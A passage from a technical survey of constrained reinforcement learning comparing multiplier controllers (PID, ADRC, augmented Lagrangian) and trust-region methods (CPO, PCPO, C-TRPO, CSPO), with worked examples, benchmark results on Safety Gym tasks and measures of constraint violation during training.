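Stooke and colleagues brought this analysis to deep reinforcement learning. They treat training as a control problem in which λ is adjusted to bring the mean episode cost to the limit, much as cruise control adjusts the throttle to hold a car at a set speed. The usual update adds up past excesses over the limit, which engineers call integral control. An integral controller tends to overshoot because the sum remains large after the error has gone. When the Doggo robot learned to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the one-variable problem.

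Their remedy is the standard industrial controller, called PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. After each batch of episodes it computes

Δ = J_C − d,
I = max(0, I + Δ),
D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C),
λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the usual update with a learning rate of K_I.

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 30 to 40, and the integral I was 20 before this update. With K_P = 0.01, K_I = 0.001 and K_D = 0.01, the new multiplier λ is 0.15 + 0.035 + 0.10 = 0.285. If the cost then drops to 20, the proportional term turns negative and λ falls to zero in one update. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 0.035 to 0.030.

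The integral term is still necessary because it keeps growing until the excess cost is gone. In the two-policy example, the right multiplier is 0.2. A controller with only the proportional term, at K_P = 0.01, would reach that value at a cost of 45, which is more than policy A incurs. The multiplier would therefore stay at 0.15, and the agent would keep using A forever.

The derivative term responds to rising cost before the cost crosses the limit. In the one-variable problem it makes the swings smaller and slower but does not damp them, like extra weight on a spring. Stooke and colleagues note that it can cause instability. Their version counts only increases in cost, so it never resists a fall. On the Doggo button task, it removed the overshoot that remained under both integral and proportional-integral control, and it slowed the rise of cost towards the limit.

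Most of their experiments concern the proportional term. On a harder Doggo task with a limit of 50, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. With integral control alone, the swings became smaller and faster as K_I increased, as the one-variable problem predicts, and eventually stopped. With a K_P of 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation was indistinguishable from noise for any K_I above 0.0001. In four tasks covering all three robots, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training when K_I was below 0.1. When K_I was higher, the fast integral term dominated.

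A fast integral term can remove the swings in cost by itself, but a proportional term is still useful for improving the return. With K_I at 0.1, the Doggo button task showed steady costs but a lower return in the long run. Stooke and colleagues plotted the weight that the policy update gave to cost, λ/(1 + λ), and found that it swung rapidly between its extremes during the first 500 iterations. At one update the policy learned almost only to avoid cost, and soon afterwards almost only to collect reward. With a K_I of 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could improve its reward at every iteration. Similarly, in the one-variable problem, a larger α shrinks the swings in x but not those in λ.

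PID control does not stop the policy from flipping between A and B. With K_P = K_I = 0.01 and an agent that always uses the best policy, λ alternates between 0 and 0.30, a wider swing than the usual update's 0.15 to 0.30. The proportional term damps the swings only when the policy responds gradually. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) extends the approach to constrained training in general and treats the model's learning as a black box. It assumes that a higher multiplier leads to a smaller constraint value, but makes no assumption about how abruptly the value changes.

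### Return-cost frontiers and a test of PID

Stooke and colleagues tuned their gains by hand. In the March 2026 version of their study comparing learned and fixed multipliers, Spoor and colleagues also tested PID control, using a single setting for all tasks. The full experiment covered eight tasks and took 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each, with ten random seeds per setting. The tasks were the four navigation tasks, all with the Point robot, and four in which simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit.

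The runs with the 25 fixed multipliers also showed how return trades off against cost on each task. Plotting each trained policy's mean return against its mean cost gives a frontier, which shows the best return the method could find at each level of cost. The slope of the frontier is the return lost per unit of cost reduction, so tightening the limit where the frontier is steep gives up a lot of return.

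The frontiers differ in shape. On the Circle task, return climbs steeply up to a cost of about 20 and hardly at all after that. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the slope is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A limit of 25 can therefore be demanding on one task and nearly irrelevant on another. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits for each task, such as 15 and 40 for the Goal task.

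The following table gives the mean cost over the last 5% of training, first for the lower limit and then for the higher one. "Gradient" is the usual multiplier update.

| Task | Limits | Best fixed λ | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 / 25 | 3.9 / 4.8 | 9.6 / 19.9 | 4.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 / 25 | 8.5 / 25.5 | 9.1 / 25.5 | 27.5 / 30.8 |
| Button | 10 / 25 | 11.4 / 14.1 | 7.8 / 26.7 | 15.6 / 24.9 |
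| Push | 10 / 25 | 11.9 / 28.1 | 8.9 / 25.4 | 10.7 / 20.4 |
| Hopper | 25 / 400 | 6.3 / 428.9 | 24.5 / 357.8 | 26.6 / 347.5 |
| Walker2d | 25 / 400 | 3.0 / 410.2 | 22.6 / 381.7 | 29.8 / 417.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 / 400 | 4.8 / 283.8 | 22.3 / 315.4 | 16.8 / 387.0 |
| Ant | 25 / 400 | 0.5 / 506.3 | 27.8 / 323.5 | 18.6 / 376.7 |

The gradient update kept the mean cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, while PID and the fixed multiplier each did so in nine. Among methods that met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven cases, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. No method met the limit of 25 on Goal. The ranking often changed between two limits on the same task. On Push, for example, only the gradient update met the lower limit, and only PID met the higher one. Results also varied widely between seeds, so a method that met the limit on average could still exceed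 it in some runs.

PID did worst on Goal with a limit of 10, where the cost ended at 27.5. Its return was 22.3, against 6.6 for the gradient update, so the agent behaved almost as if the limit were 25. The small gains probably explain this. Spoor and colleagues used K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, while the learning rate of the gradient update was 0.035. The best fixed multiplier for this task and limit was 4.67. With a K_I of 0.0001, raising the multiplier from 1 to that value through the integral term would take about 36,700 units of accumulated excess cost, or an average of 21 units in each of the run's 1,750 updates. The excess had fallen to 17.5 per update by the end of training, so the multiplier was most likely still climbing.

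The proportional gain was also too small to matter. Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.1 on the original version of this task, a thousand times the value that Spoor and colleagues used. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common in practice and say a broader search would be informative. Their results are therefore good evidence that PID with these gains is no better than the usual update, but weak evidence about how PID performs with gains chosen for the task.

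### A moving target and an estimate of the disturbance

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly criticize sensitivity to the gains. They borrow another controller from engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which adds two components to PID.

The first is a target that moves. An untrained agent may be far over the limit, and a controller that tries to remove the whole excess at once will overreact. ADRC starts the target at the current cost and lowers it gradually. If the cost starts at 65 and isn't changing, and the limit is 25, the target at time t is

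25 + 40(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1 the target is about 54 at t = 10 and 27 at t = 50. It approaches the limit without ever dipping below it.

The second component, called an observer, continually estimates the combined effect of everything other than the multiplier that affects the cost, such as noise and the policy's own learning. The controller then adjusts λ to cancel that effect. A setting ω determines how quickly the observer adapts, and the algorithm raises it as needed using recent costs. If the target stays at the limit and ω stays fixed, the rule reduces to PID, with K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁ and K_D = k₂ + ω, where k₁ and k₂ are the controller's two basic gains. ADRC is thus PID with a gentler start and with gains linked through ω, which adapts.

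With PPO on the CarButton task, 90% of training episodes exceeded the cost limit under the usual update, 85% under PID and 50% under ADRC. The average cost was 84 under the usual update, 69 under PID and 34 under ADRC, all above the limit of 25. ADRC also had the lowest violation rate on the other three tasks in the comparison, while PID did worse than the usual update on two of them. On the RacecarGoal task, removing either the moving target or the adaptive ω raised ADRC's violation rate from 33% to between 54% and 65%, compared with 79% for PID.

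The CarButton result looks fragile. Zhang and colleagues ran the same task separately with PPO and report rates of 94% for ADRC and 99.9% for both of the others. With DDPG and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience, every controller exceeded the limit in about 99% of episodes. Several DDPG and TD3 results are also mislabeled, appearing under CarPush in one table and under CarGoal in another, with the labels for PID and the usual update swapped.

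A lower violation rate doesn't necessarily mean smaller swings, because a policy that stays further below the limit on average will exceed it in fewer episodes, whether or not the multiplier is steady. On a speed-limited Hopper task, ADRC cut the share of violating episodes from 40% under PID to 17%, but it also lowered the average cost from 23.9 to 17.4 and the average reward from 1,366 to 1,156.

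### Solving for the multiplier after each batch

PID and ADRC still adjust λ based on past costs. An alternative is to compute the best λ from scratch after each batch, but the obvious way to do this makes the oscillation worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a fixed policy the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the value that minimizes it is zero if the cost is under the limit and the largest permitted value if the cost is even slightly over. In the two-policy example, A would trigger the maximum penalty and B none, so the agent would flip between them at every iteration.

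Adding a quadratic term in λ removes the jump. The multiplier is then zero up to the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it. This amounts to proportional control with no integral term, and it has the same drawback that the multiplier can stay positive only if the violation persists.

Yu and colleagues therefore start the penalty earlier. They add the ordinary mean cost to a second mean that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty, and λ becomes positive when the sum exceeds the limit. If all episodes have the same cost, λ becomes positive once that cost exceeds half the limit. A simple search finds the new λ for each batch, so the multiplier needs no learning rate.

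For small problems with an entropy bonus, the policy and multiplier provably settle down if they do not react too strongly to each other. Roughly, a change in λ must alter the policy in a way that causes a smaller change in λ. The policy and multiplier settle at the true constrained optimum only if the designer sets the strength of the quadratic term to a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which is unknown before training. The method replaces a learning rate with other settings that need tuning.

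They tested the method with neural networks on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see only camera images. In 6 of 18 settings, the trained agents earned a higher mean reward than the human baseline while keeping the mean cost within the limit. This is a strong result for the agents, but comparing them with human players does not show how much the new multiplier rule contributed.

### Quadratic penalties and a multiplier for every state

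Platt and Barr's quadratic penalty is still used alongside the multiplier λ, in a method called the augmented Lagrangian. With penalty strength ρ, the policy responds to an effective multiplier of λ plus ρ times the current excess. The penalty term changes immediately with the excess, like a proportional term, while λ adjusts more slowly.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point in several steps. Its training curves show a steadier multiplier and a faster approach to the safety threshold than with the standard Lagrangian. The penalty adds almost no computation, and training time stayed about the same when it was added to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that learns from stored experience.

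Oscillation is a bigger problem when the constraint applies to each state separately. A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, which can make a robot too cautious in open space and not cautious enough next to an obstacle. Some methods therefore train a second neural network to output a multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes why these multipliers oscillate more than a single one does. A neural network generalizes, so raising the multiplier near an obstacle also raises it in safe places nearby. And once the policy learns to avoid a dangerous area, the training data no longer include that area, so the network may stop assigning it a high multiplier.

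Their method, ALaM, combines a quadratic penalty with a different way of training the multiplier network. For each state s in a batch, it computes a target

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where F(s) is the predicted future cost from that state. If λ(s) is 0.5, ρ is 2 and F(s) is 0.3, the target is 1.1. The network then takes several small steps towards these targets. Older methods instead push the network's parameters in the direction that raises λ wherever there is a violation, with no control over how far λ actually moves in any given state. The first step is much the same in both cases when the target is positive, so any advantage depends on the later steps, which can correct an overshoot as long as the targets stay fixed. The multiplier network updates only once every 200 policy steps, and ρ grows by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5, while violations remain too large.

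The experiments cover eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, and all the Lagrangian methods are built on SAC. Both the single multiplier and the older multiplier network oscillated strongly. PID and an existing augmented Lagrangian method with one multiplier reduced the swings, but often with a lower final return. ALaM was steadier and had the best overall balance of return and cost. Returning to the older way of training the network while keeping the penalty made the oscillations grow again, so the penalty alone does not account for the improvement.

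The multiplier maps are also plausible. As the robot speeds up, the high values spread outwards from the obstacles, which fits its longer braking distance. With the older network, almost the whole map has high values at high speed.

The convergence proof for ALaM assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy, that the predicted cost is a convex one, and that each policy update finds the exact optimum. With deep networks, none of these conditions holds in general. The comparison with PID also does not show how much the choice of gains affected the results. Zhang, Yang and colleagues write that PID often fails to beat the standard update in practice, citing an earlier version of the study by Spoor and colleagues.

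## Constrained policy optimization and its guarantee

The multiplier rules described so far mostly respond to costs that the agent has already incurred. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts the cost of a new policy before the agent uses it and picks an update whose predicted cost is within the limit. CPO still has a multiplier but calculates it from scratch at every update, so the multiplier has no learning rate.

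### Predicting the cost of a new policy

All of the agent's data come from its current policy π, but a new policy π′ will visit different states. Sham Kakade and John Langford published an exact formula for the resulting change in cost in 2002:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (average of A_C(s, a) when the agent follows π′) / (1 − γ).

Here A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy, which the agent can estimate. But the average is over the states that the new policy will visit, and the agent has no sample of those. CPO uses the states that the old policy visits instead. It can reweight the recorded actions, so it needs no new data for them. If the new policy would raise an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, each recorded use of that action counts 1.5 times.

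This estimate, the surrogate cost, is accurate for very small changes in policy. But a robot that learns to drive much faster will also reach more places where it cannot brake in time, and the surrogate does not account for those.

The size of the error depends on how much the two policies differ. A simple measure for a single state is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, known as the total variation distance. If the new policy shifts 7 percentage points of probability from one action to another, the distance is 0.07. Let D be the average distance over the states that the old policy visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that

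J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ [surrogate average of A_C + 2γεD/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ),

where

ε = the maximum over all states s of |Σₐ π′(a|s) A_C(s, a)|.

Suppose the agent chose one action with the new policy and then went back to the old one. ε is the most that this would change the expected future cost in any state. If the policies are identical, ε is zero.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) converts an average per step into a total. The other arises because a different action can change every later state, and the discounted weights of those later steps sum to γ/(1 − γ). A matching inequality limits how far the reward can fall. Earlier results of this kind used the largest distance in any state, whereas D is an average, which is easier to estimate and control from samples.

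CPO keeps D small by using a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy. It measures the move by the KL divergence, which for a single state is Σₐ π′(a|s) log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)). If a policy goes from choosing one of two actions 50% of the time to choosing it 57% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.01. D cannot exceed the square root of half the average KL divergence, so capping the average KL divergence also caps D.

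From these inequalities, Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that provably never lowers the reward and never exceeds the limit, provided that the first policy is feasible. It adds an allowance for the worst-case error to the predicted cost. When γ is close to 1 the allowance is so large that the policy may hardly move. CPO therefore drops the allowance and relies on the trust region, with a cap of δ:

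maximize the surrogate average of the reward advantage,
subject to J_C(π) + (surrogate average of A_C)/(1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

Without the cost constraint, this is the update of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an earlier algorithm by John Schulman and colleagues.

### One update, step by step

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy. From these, the algorithm estimates the mean cost J_C and two gradients, which give the effect of each network parameter on the surrogate reward (g) and on the surrogate cost (b).
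2. It replaces reward and cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. If Δ is the change in the parameters, the problem is now to maximize gᵀΔ subject to J_C − d + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ. The matrix H describes how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities.
3. It solves this simpler problem through its dual, which has one unknown for each cost and one for the trust region. The solution is Δ = H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ, where λ is the multiplier on cost and κ scales the step to fit the trust region. Inverting H is impractical for a large network, so the algorithm approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by an iterative procedure, the conjugate gradient method.
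4. It checks the proposed step against the surrogate cost and the KL cap, using the same batch. If the step fails, the algorithm shortens it and checks again (a backtracking line search).

A policy with two parameters, x and y, shows how the multiplier works. Suppose raising either parameter by 1 adds 1 unit of reward, raising x by 1 also adds 1 unit of cost, and y has no effect on cost. Let H be the identity matrix and δ be 0.01, so a step can be at most √0.02, or about 0.141, long.

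| Current cost | Change in x | Change in y | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more under the limit | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 under | +0.05 | +0.132 | 0.62 |
| At the limit | 0 | +0.141 | 1 |
| 0.1 over | −0.1 | +0.1 | 2 |
| 0.2 over | −0.141 | 0 | none (recovery step) |

When the cost is well below its limit, the multiplier is zero and the constraint has no effect. When the cost is at the limit, the multiplier exactly cancels the part of the reward gradient that would raise the cost, and the policy improves only through y. In the two-policy example, the same calculation immediately gives an agent at the limit a multiplier of 0.2, whereas the learned multiplier kept swinging around that value.

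In the last row, no step within the trust region can bring the predicted cost back to the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows:

Δ = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

CPO also runs a line search after this recovery step. It may need several recovery steps in a row after a bad update, or at the start of training if the initial policy is far over the limit.

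Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. They add a nonnegative amount to the cost of each step and apply the limit to the larger total. In their experiments, this amount is the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps (20 for the more complex robots). A small neural network makes the prediction and keeps learning during training. The agent therefore incurs a cost for approaching an unsafe state as well as for being in one. The added amount also smooths the cost, which helps when unsafe states are rare.

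### How much the bound guarantees

For the trust-region update, the worst-case bound is

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where πₖ₊₁ is the policy after the update and ε is defined as above, with the old policy's cost advantages.

With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows the expected discounted cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, as in Safety Gym, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. With a limit of 25, the bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.054.

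Even a modest update can have a larger ε than that. Suppose a state has two actions whose expected future costs differ by 5, and the update shifts 7 percentage points of probability to the worse one. Then ε is at least 0.35, and the permitted excess is at least 490, almost five times the highest possible cost. ε can be even larger because it is a maximum over all states, while the trust region limits only the policy's average change across states, so the policy may change completely in a rarely visited state. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, for which the permitted excess is about 5,600ε and the highest possible cost is 200.

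A smaller trust region helps, because ε shrinks with it. If the policy changes equally in every state and the costs of the two actions still differ by 5, the permitted excess is proportional to δ and falls to about 1 when δ is 0.00002. Each step would then be about 22 times shorter than at δ = 0.01. Achiam and colleagues replaced their fully guaranteed update because it made such slow progress.

The bound is a worst case, and the actual excess after one update is usually far smaller. The bound is more useful for justifying the method than for predicting the excess. It shows that the surrogate reasonably approximates the true cost when the policy changes little, and that the approximation is riskier over long horizons.

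The theorem also applies only to the exact solution of the trust-region problem. In practice, CPO uses a finite batch, estimated advantages, linear and quadratic approximations and an approximate H⁻¹. Its line search checks the surrogate cost, not the new policy's actual cost. When the problem has no solution, CPO takes a recovery step, which the theorem doesn't cover.

These approximations matter in practice. Achiam and colleagues found that with one common way of estimating advantages, CPO substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps on the more complex robots. They fixed this by giving distant costs less weight in the estimate, using a setting they chose by trial. The "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" they claim in their abstract is therefore a property of the idealized update, and experiments are needed to show whether the program comes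 close to it.

### The Circle and Gather experiments

The 2017 experiments used three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid. All three trained on Circle, which meant running around a circle without leaving a narrow strip. The point and the ant also trained on Gather, where collecting an apple earns a reward of 10 and collecting a bomb incurs a cost of 1. The cost limits were 5 or 10 on Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 on Gather, where a limit of 0.1 allows roughly one bomb every ten episodes and 0.2 allows one every five.

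The main baseline was a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region steps as CPO but learned its multiplier gradually. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit on all five tasks and kept it near there, without earning less reward than the baseline. The baseline usually met the limit by the end of training, but often overcorrected or undercorrected before then.

Primal-dual optimization failed most clearly late in the Ant-Circle runs. The average cost stayed approximately within the limit until around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then spiked because running required a much higher multiplier, and the multiplier could rise only gradually. Achiam and colleagues argue that starting with a high multiplier would not reliably prevent this, because it may have fallen by the time the agent discovers the risky behavior. CPO avoids this delay because its multiplier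 depends only on the current batch.

The learning curves for four of the five tasks show the shaped cost, which is the quantity CPO limited. The fifth task, Point-Gather, had episodes of only 15 steps and no cost shaping. In a separate test on the original cost, CPO without shaping nearly met the limit, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess. CPO also did better than fixed penalties in the same paper's comparison.

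### The 2019 Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, tested CPO on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym and got the opposite result. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, and with plain PPO and TRPO, which ignored the cost. They ran each method with three random seeds per environment.

The table gives averages over all 18 environments as fractions of plain PPO's result. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's mean episode cost exceeded the limit of 25, and "cost in training" is the average cost per step over the whole run.

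| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO removed only about half of the excess that TRPO produced, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. CPO's return was higher, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. CPO did best with the Point and Car robots, where its excess was about 0.36. With the four-legged Doggo, its excess was 1.07, slightly worse than that of unconstrained PPO. The Lagrangian methods met the limit almost exactly with Doggo, but their returns were 0.05 or less, so they had learned hardly any of the task.

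Ray and colleagues note that the result contradicts the 2017 paper. Achiam gives the fullest explanation in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). CPO kept the surrogate cost within its limit, so he suspects that the surrogate approximated the real cost poorly in these environments, which he considers harder than the earlier ones.

This would also explain why the Lagrangian methods did better, although they rely on similar approximations. Suppose that after every update the real cost is 20 units higher than the surrogate predicted. A CPO agent with a cost of 45 and a limit of 25 picks an update that should bring the cost down to 25, but ends up at 45 again. Because CPO calculates each update afresh, it will make the same mistake next time. A learned multiplier would keep rising until the excess was gone, because it has the integral term that CPO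 lacks.

Other differences between the two sets of experiments may have contributed. Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping, which had given CPO a safety margin. Their batches for Point and Car held 30 episodes, compared with 200 for Ant-Circle in 2017, so their estimates of mean cost were probably noisier. They also tuned each method by hand and warn that none of the results show the best a method can do. Rather than repair CPO in his thesis, Achiam turned to the PID Lagrangian methods he had developed with Stooke and Abbeel.

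### Projecting back to the limit

PCPO, the algorithm introduced in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), also constrains each update but splits it into two steps. It first takes an ordinary TRPO step that ignores the cost, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit.

In the two-parameter example, a PCPO agent 0.2 over the limit would first raise x and y by 0.1 each, then lower x by 0.3. The net change, x down by 0.2 and y up by 0.1, brings the predicted cost exactly to the limit and keeps the improvement in y. CPO's recovery step would lower x by 0.141 and leave y unchanged. However, PCPO may leave the trust region. Its worst-case bound is the same as CPO's if the current policy is feasible, but loosens as the current violation grows.

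Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic-control tasks. On average, it had 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the best existing methods. But the projection can waste part of a step. At the constraint limit in the example, PCPO would raise y by only 0.1, compared with 0.141 for CPO.

Two later methods avoid the large matrix H. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) introduces FOCOPS, which first finds the best new action probabilities, ignoring whether the network can represent them. This problem has a nearly explicit solution. FOCOPS then trains the network to match these probabilities on the recorded states, using only ordinary gradients. It has an approximate worst-case bound on violations, and it outperformed CPO in the paper's own tests.

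The second method, CUP, comes from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022). Like PCPO, it improves the reward first and then projects, but it penalizes the distance between the old and new policies instead of capping it. The paper derives worst-case bounds on the loss of reward and on the constraint violation. If the coefficients of the two steps shrink to zero during training, the bounds imply that the reward improves steadily and the violation approaches zero.

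### A trust region that stops short of the limit

In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) attribute CPO's overshooting to noisy estimates of cost advantages and to the fact that the constraint does not affect updates until the policy is close to the limit. The first row of the two-parameter table shows the second cause, as the policy moves straight toward the limit at full speed.

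Their algorithm, C-TRPO, builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies. It adds a barrier term to the KL divergence that grows without bound as the new policy approaches the limit. One version of the term is

β(r − 1 − log r),

where r is the old policy's gap to the limit divided by the new policy's gap, and β sets the strength of the barrier.

Suppose the limit is 25, the current cost is 15 and β is 1. A new policy with a cost of 20 would halve the gap, so r would be 2 and the barrier term would be 0.31. At a cost of 24, the barrier term would be 6.7. With δ = 0.01, the cost can rise only to about 16.3 in one update, even if the KL part is zero. Each update can use up at most 13% of the remaining gap, so the policy can approach the limit but never cross it.

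That guarantee again holds only for the exact update and requires a feasible starting policy. The barrier term depends on the new policy's cost, which isn't known in advance, so C-TRPO estimates it from cost advantages, as CPO does. If an estimation error leads to a policy that exceeds the limit, the barrier is no longer defined and C-TRPO switches to a recovery step that only reduces cost. In experiments by Milosevic and colleagues, C-TRPO had fewer violations than common alternatives, at similar returns.

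### A correction scaled to the slope

The most recent of these methods, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), goes back to a learned multiplier but borrows the idea of calculating how far the policy is from the limit. Its starting point is that the same excess cost can require a large or small change of policy. To a linear approximation, the shortest distance back to the limit is the excess divided by the length of the cost gradient. If the cost is 10 over the limit, the parameters must move by 2 when the gradient has length 5, but by only 0.2 when it has length 50.

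An ordinary multiplier ignores this. It pushes harder where the slope is steep, which is where a small push would be enough. CSPO adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the cost exceeds the limit:

effective multiplier = λ + α × excess / (length of the cost gradient)²,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the violation that the correction aims to remove. With α = 0.3, the correction in the example moves the parameters towards the limit by 0.6 on the gentle slope and 0.06 on the steep one, before the learning rate scales the step. Without the division by the squared gradient length, it would be the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian. The correction vanishes once the policy is feasible, so it does not change which policy is best.

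Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The table shows return and mean episode cost near the end of training for four of the methods on seven tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
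| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| CarButton | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| PointButton | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

CPO did much better here than in 2019. It met the limit on three of the seven tasks, came within about 3 units of it on three others, and missed by a large margin only on CarButton. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on four tasks and came within 2 units on the other three. Belouadah and colleagues used a newer library and rebuilt versions of the tasks, so CPO's poor results in 2019 may have come partly from the implementation or its settings.

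C-TRPO had lower costs than CPO on the three walking and running tasks, but exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks. A barrier evidently offers limited protection when the algorithm has to estimate where the limit is. PCPO earned rewards of 1,729 on Ant and 4,706 on Humanoid, well below CPO's, as the shorter steps in the two-parameter example would suggest. Its costs on these tasks were also lower.

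CSPO met the limit on all seven tasks and had the highest return of the methods in the table that did so. The comparison somewhat favors CSPO because Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for the two families of tasks (0.85 for walking and running, 0.3 for navigation). They also warn that the correction depends on accurate cost gradients, which are hard to estimate when costs are rare or change abruptly.

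## Counting violations during training

Most of the results so far are costs measured near the end of training. A run that ends within the limit may have exceeded it for most of training, and researchers measure the excess in several ways.

### Four measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the expected cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues also report the average cost per step over all of training, which they call the cost rate. With their limit and episode length, a cost rate of 0.025 means the average cost of a training episode was exactly at the limit. Other researchers count the share of iterations or episodes over the limit. Theorists usually add up the excess of every policy that was over the limit and ignore those under it. This total is called the positive excess or strong constraint violation.

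The table compares three short training runs with a limit of 25. In the first, the agent alternates between policies A and B from the two-policy example.

| Mean episode cost at each iteration | Final cost | Average cost | Iterations over the limit | Net excess | Positive excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 10, 40, 10 | 10 | 25 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 26, 26, 26, 26 | 26 | 26 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 4 |
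| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 60 |

The third run has the lowest final cost and the fewest iterations over the limit, but the largest positive excess. The second run never meets the limit but has the smallest positive excess. The first run would have ended with a cost of 40 if training had stopped one iteration earlier.

Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate because it tracks harm directly. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events, whether or not they pushed an episode over the limit. The rate can also be compared between runs of different lengths, although averaging over a very long run can hide a bad start. They concede that the cost rate cannot distinguish large swings from a steady cost with the same average. For example, the first run has the same cost rate as a run that stays at 25.

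Positive excess can also miss violations, because theorists calculate it from each policy's expected cost and not from the cost of individual episodes. An agent that alternates between A and B adds 15 to its positive excess every second episode. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin before each episode adds nothing, because its expected cost is always 25, but on average it uses A just as often and does as much harm.

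### How errors cancel

Much of the theory on violations during training treats training as a sequence of K episodes, with a new policy for each. The theorems bound the total regret, which is the reward lost compared with always using the best feasible policy, and the total constraint violation. If both totals grow more slowly than K, for example in proportion to √K, the average regret and the average violation per episode approach zero.

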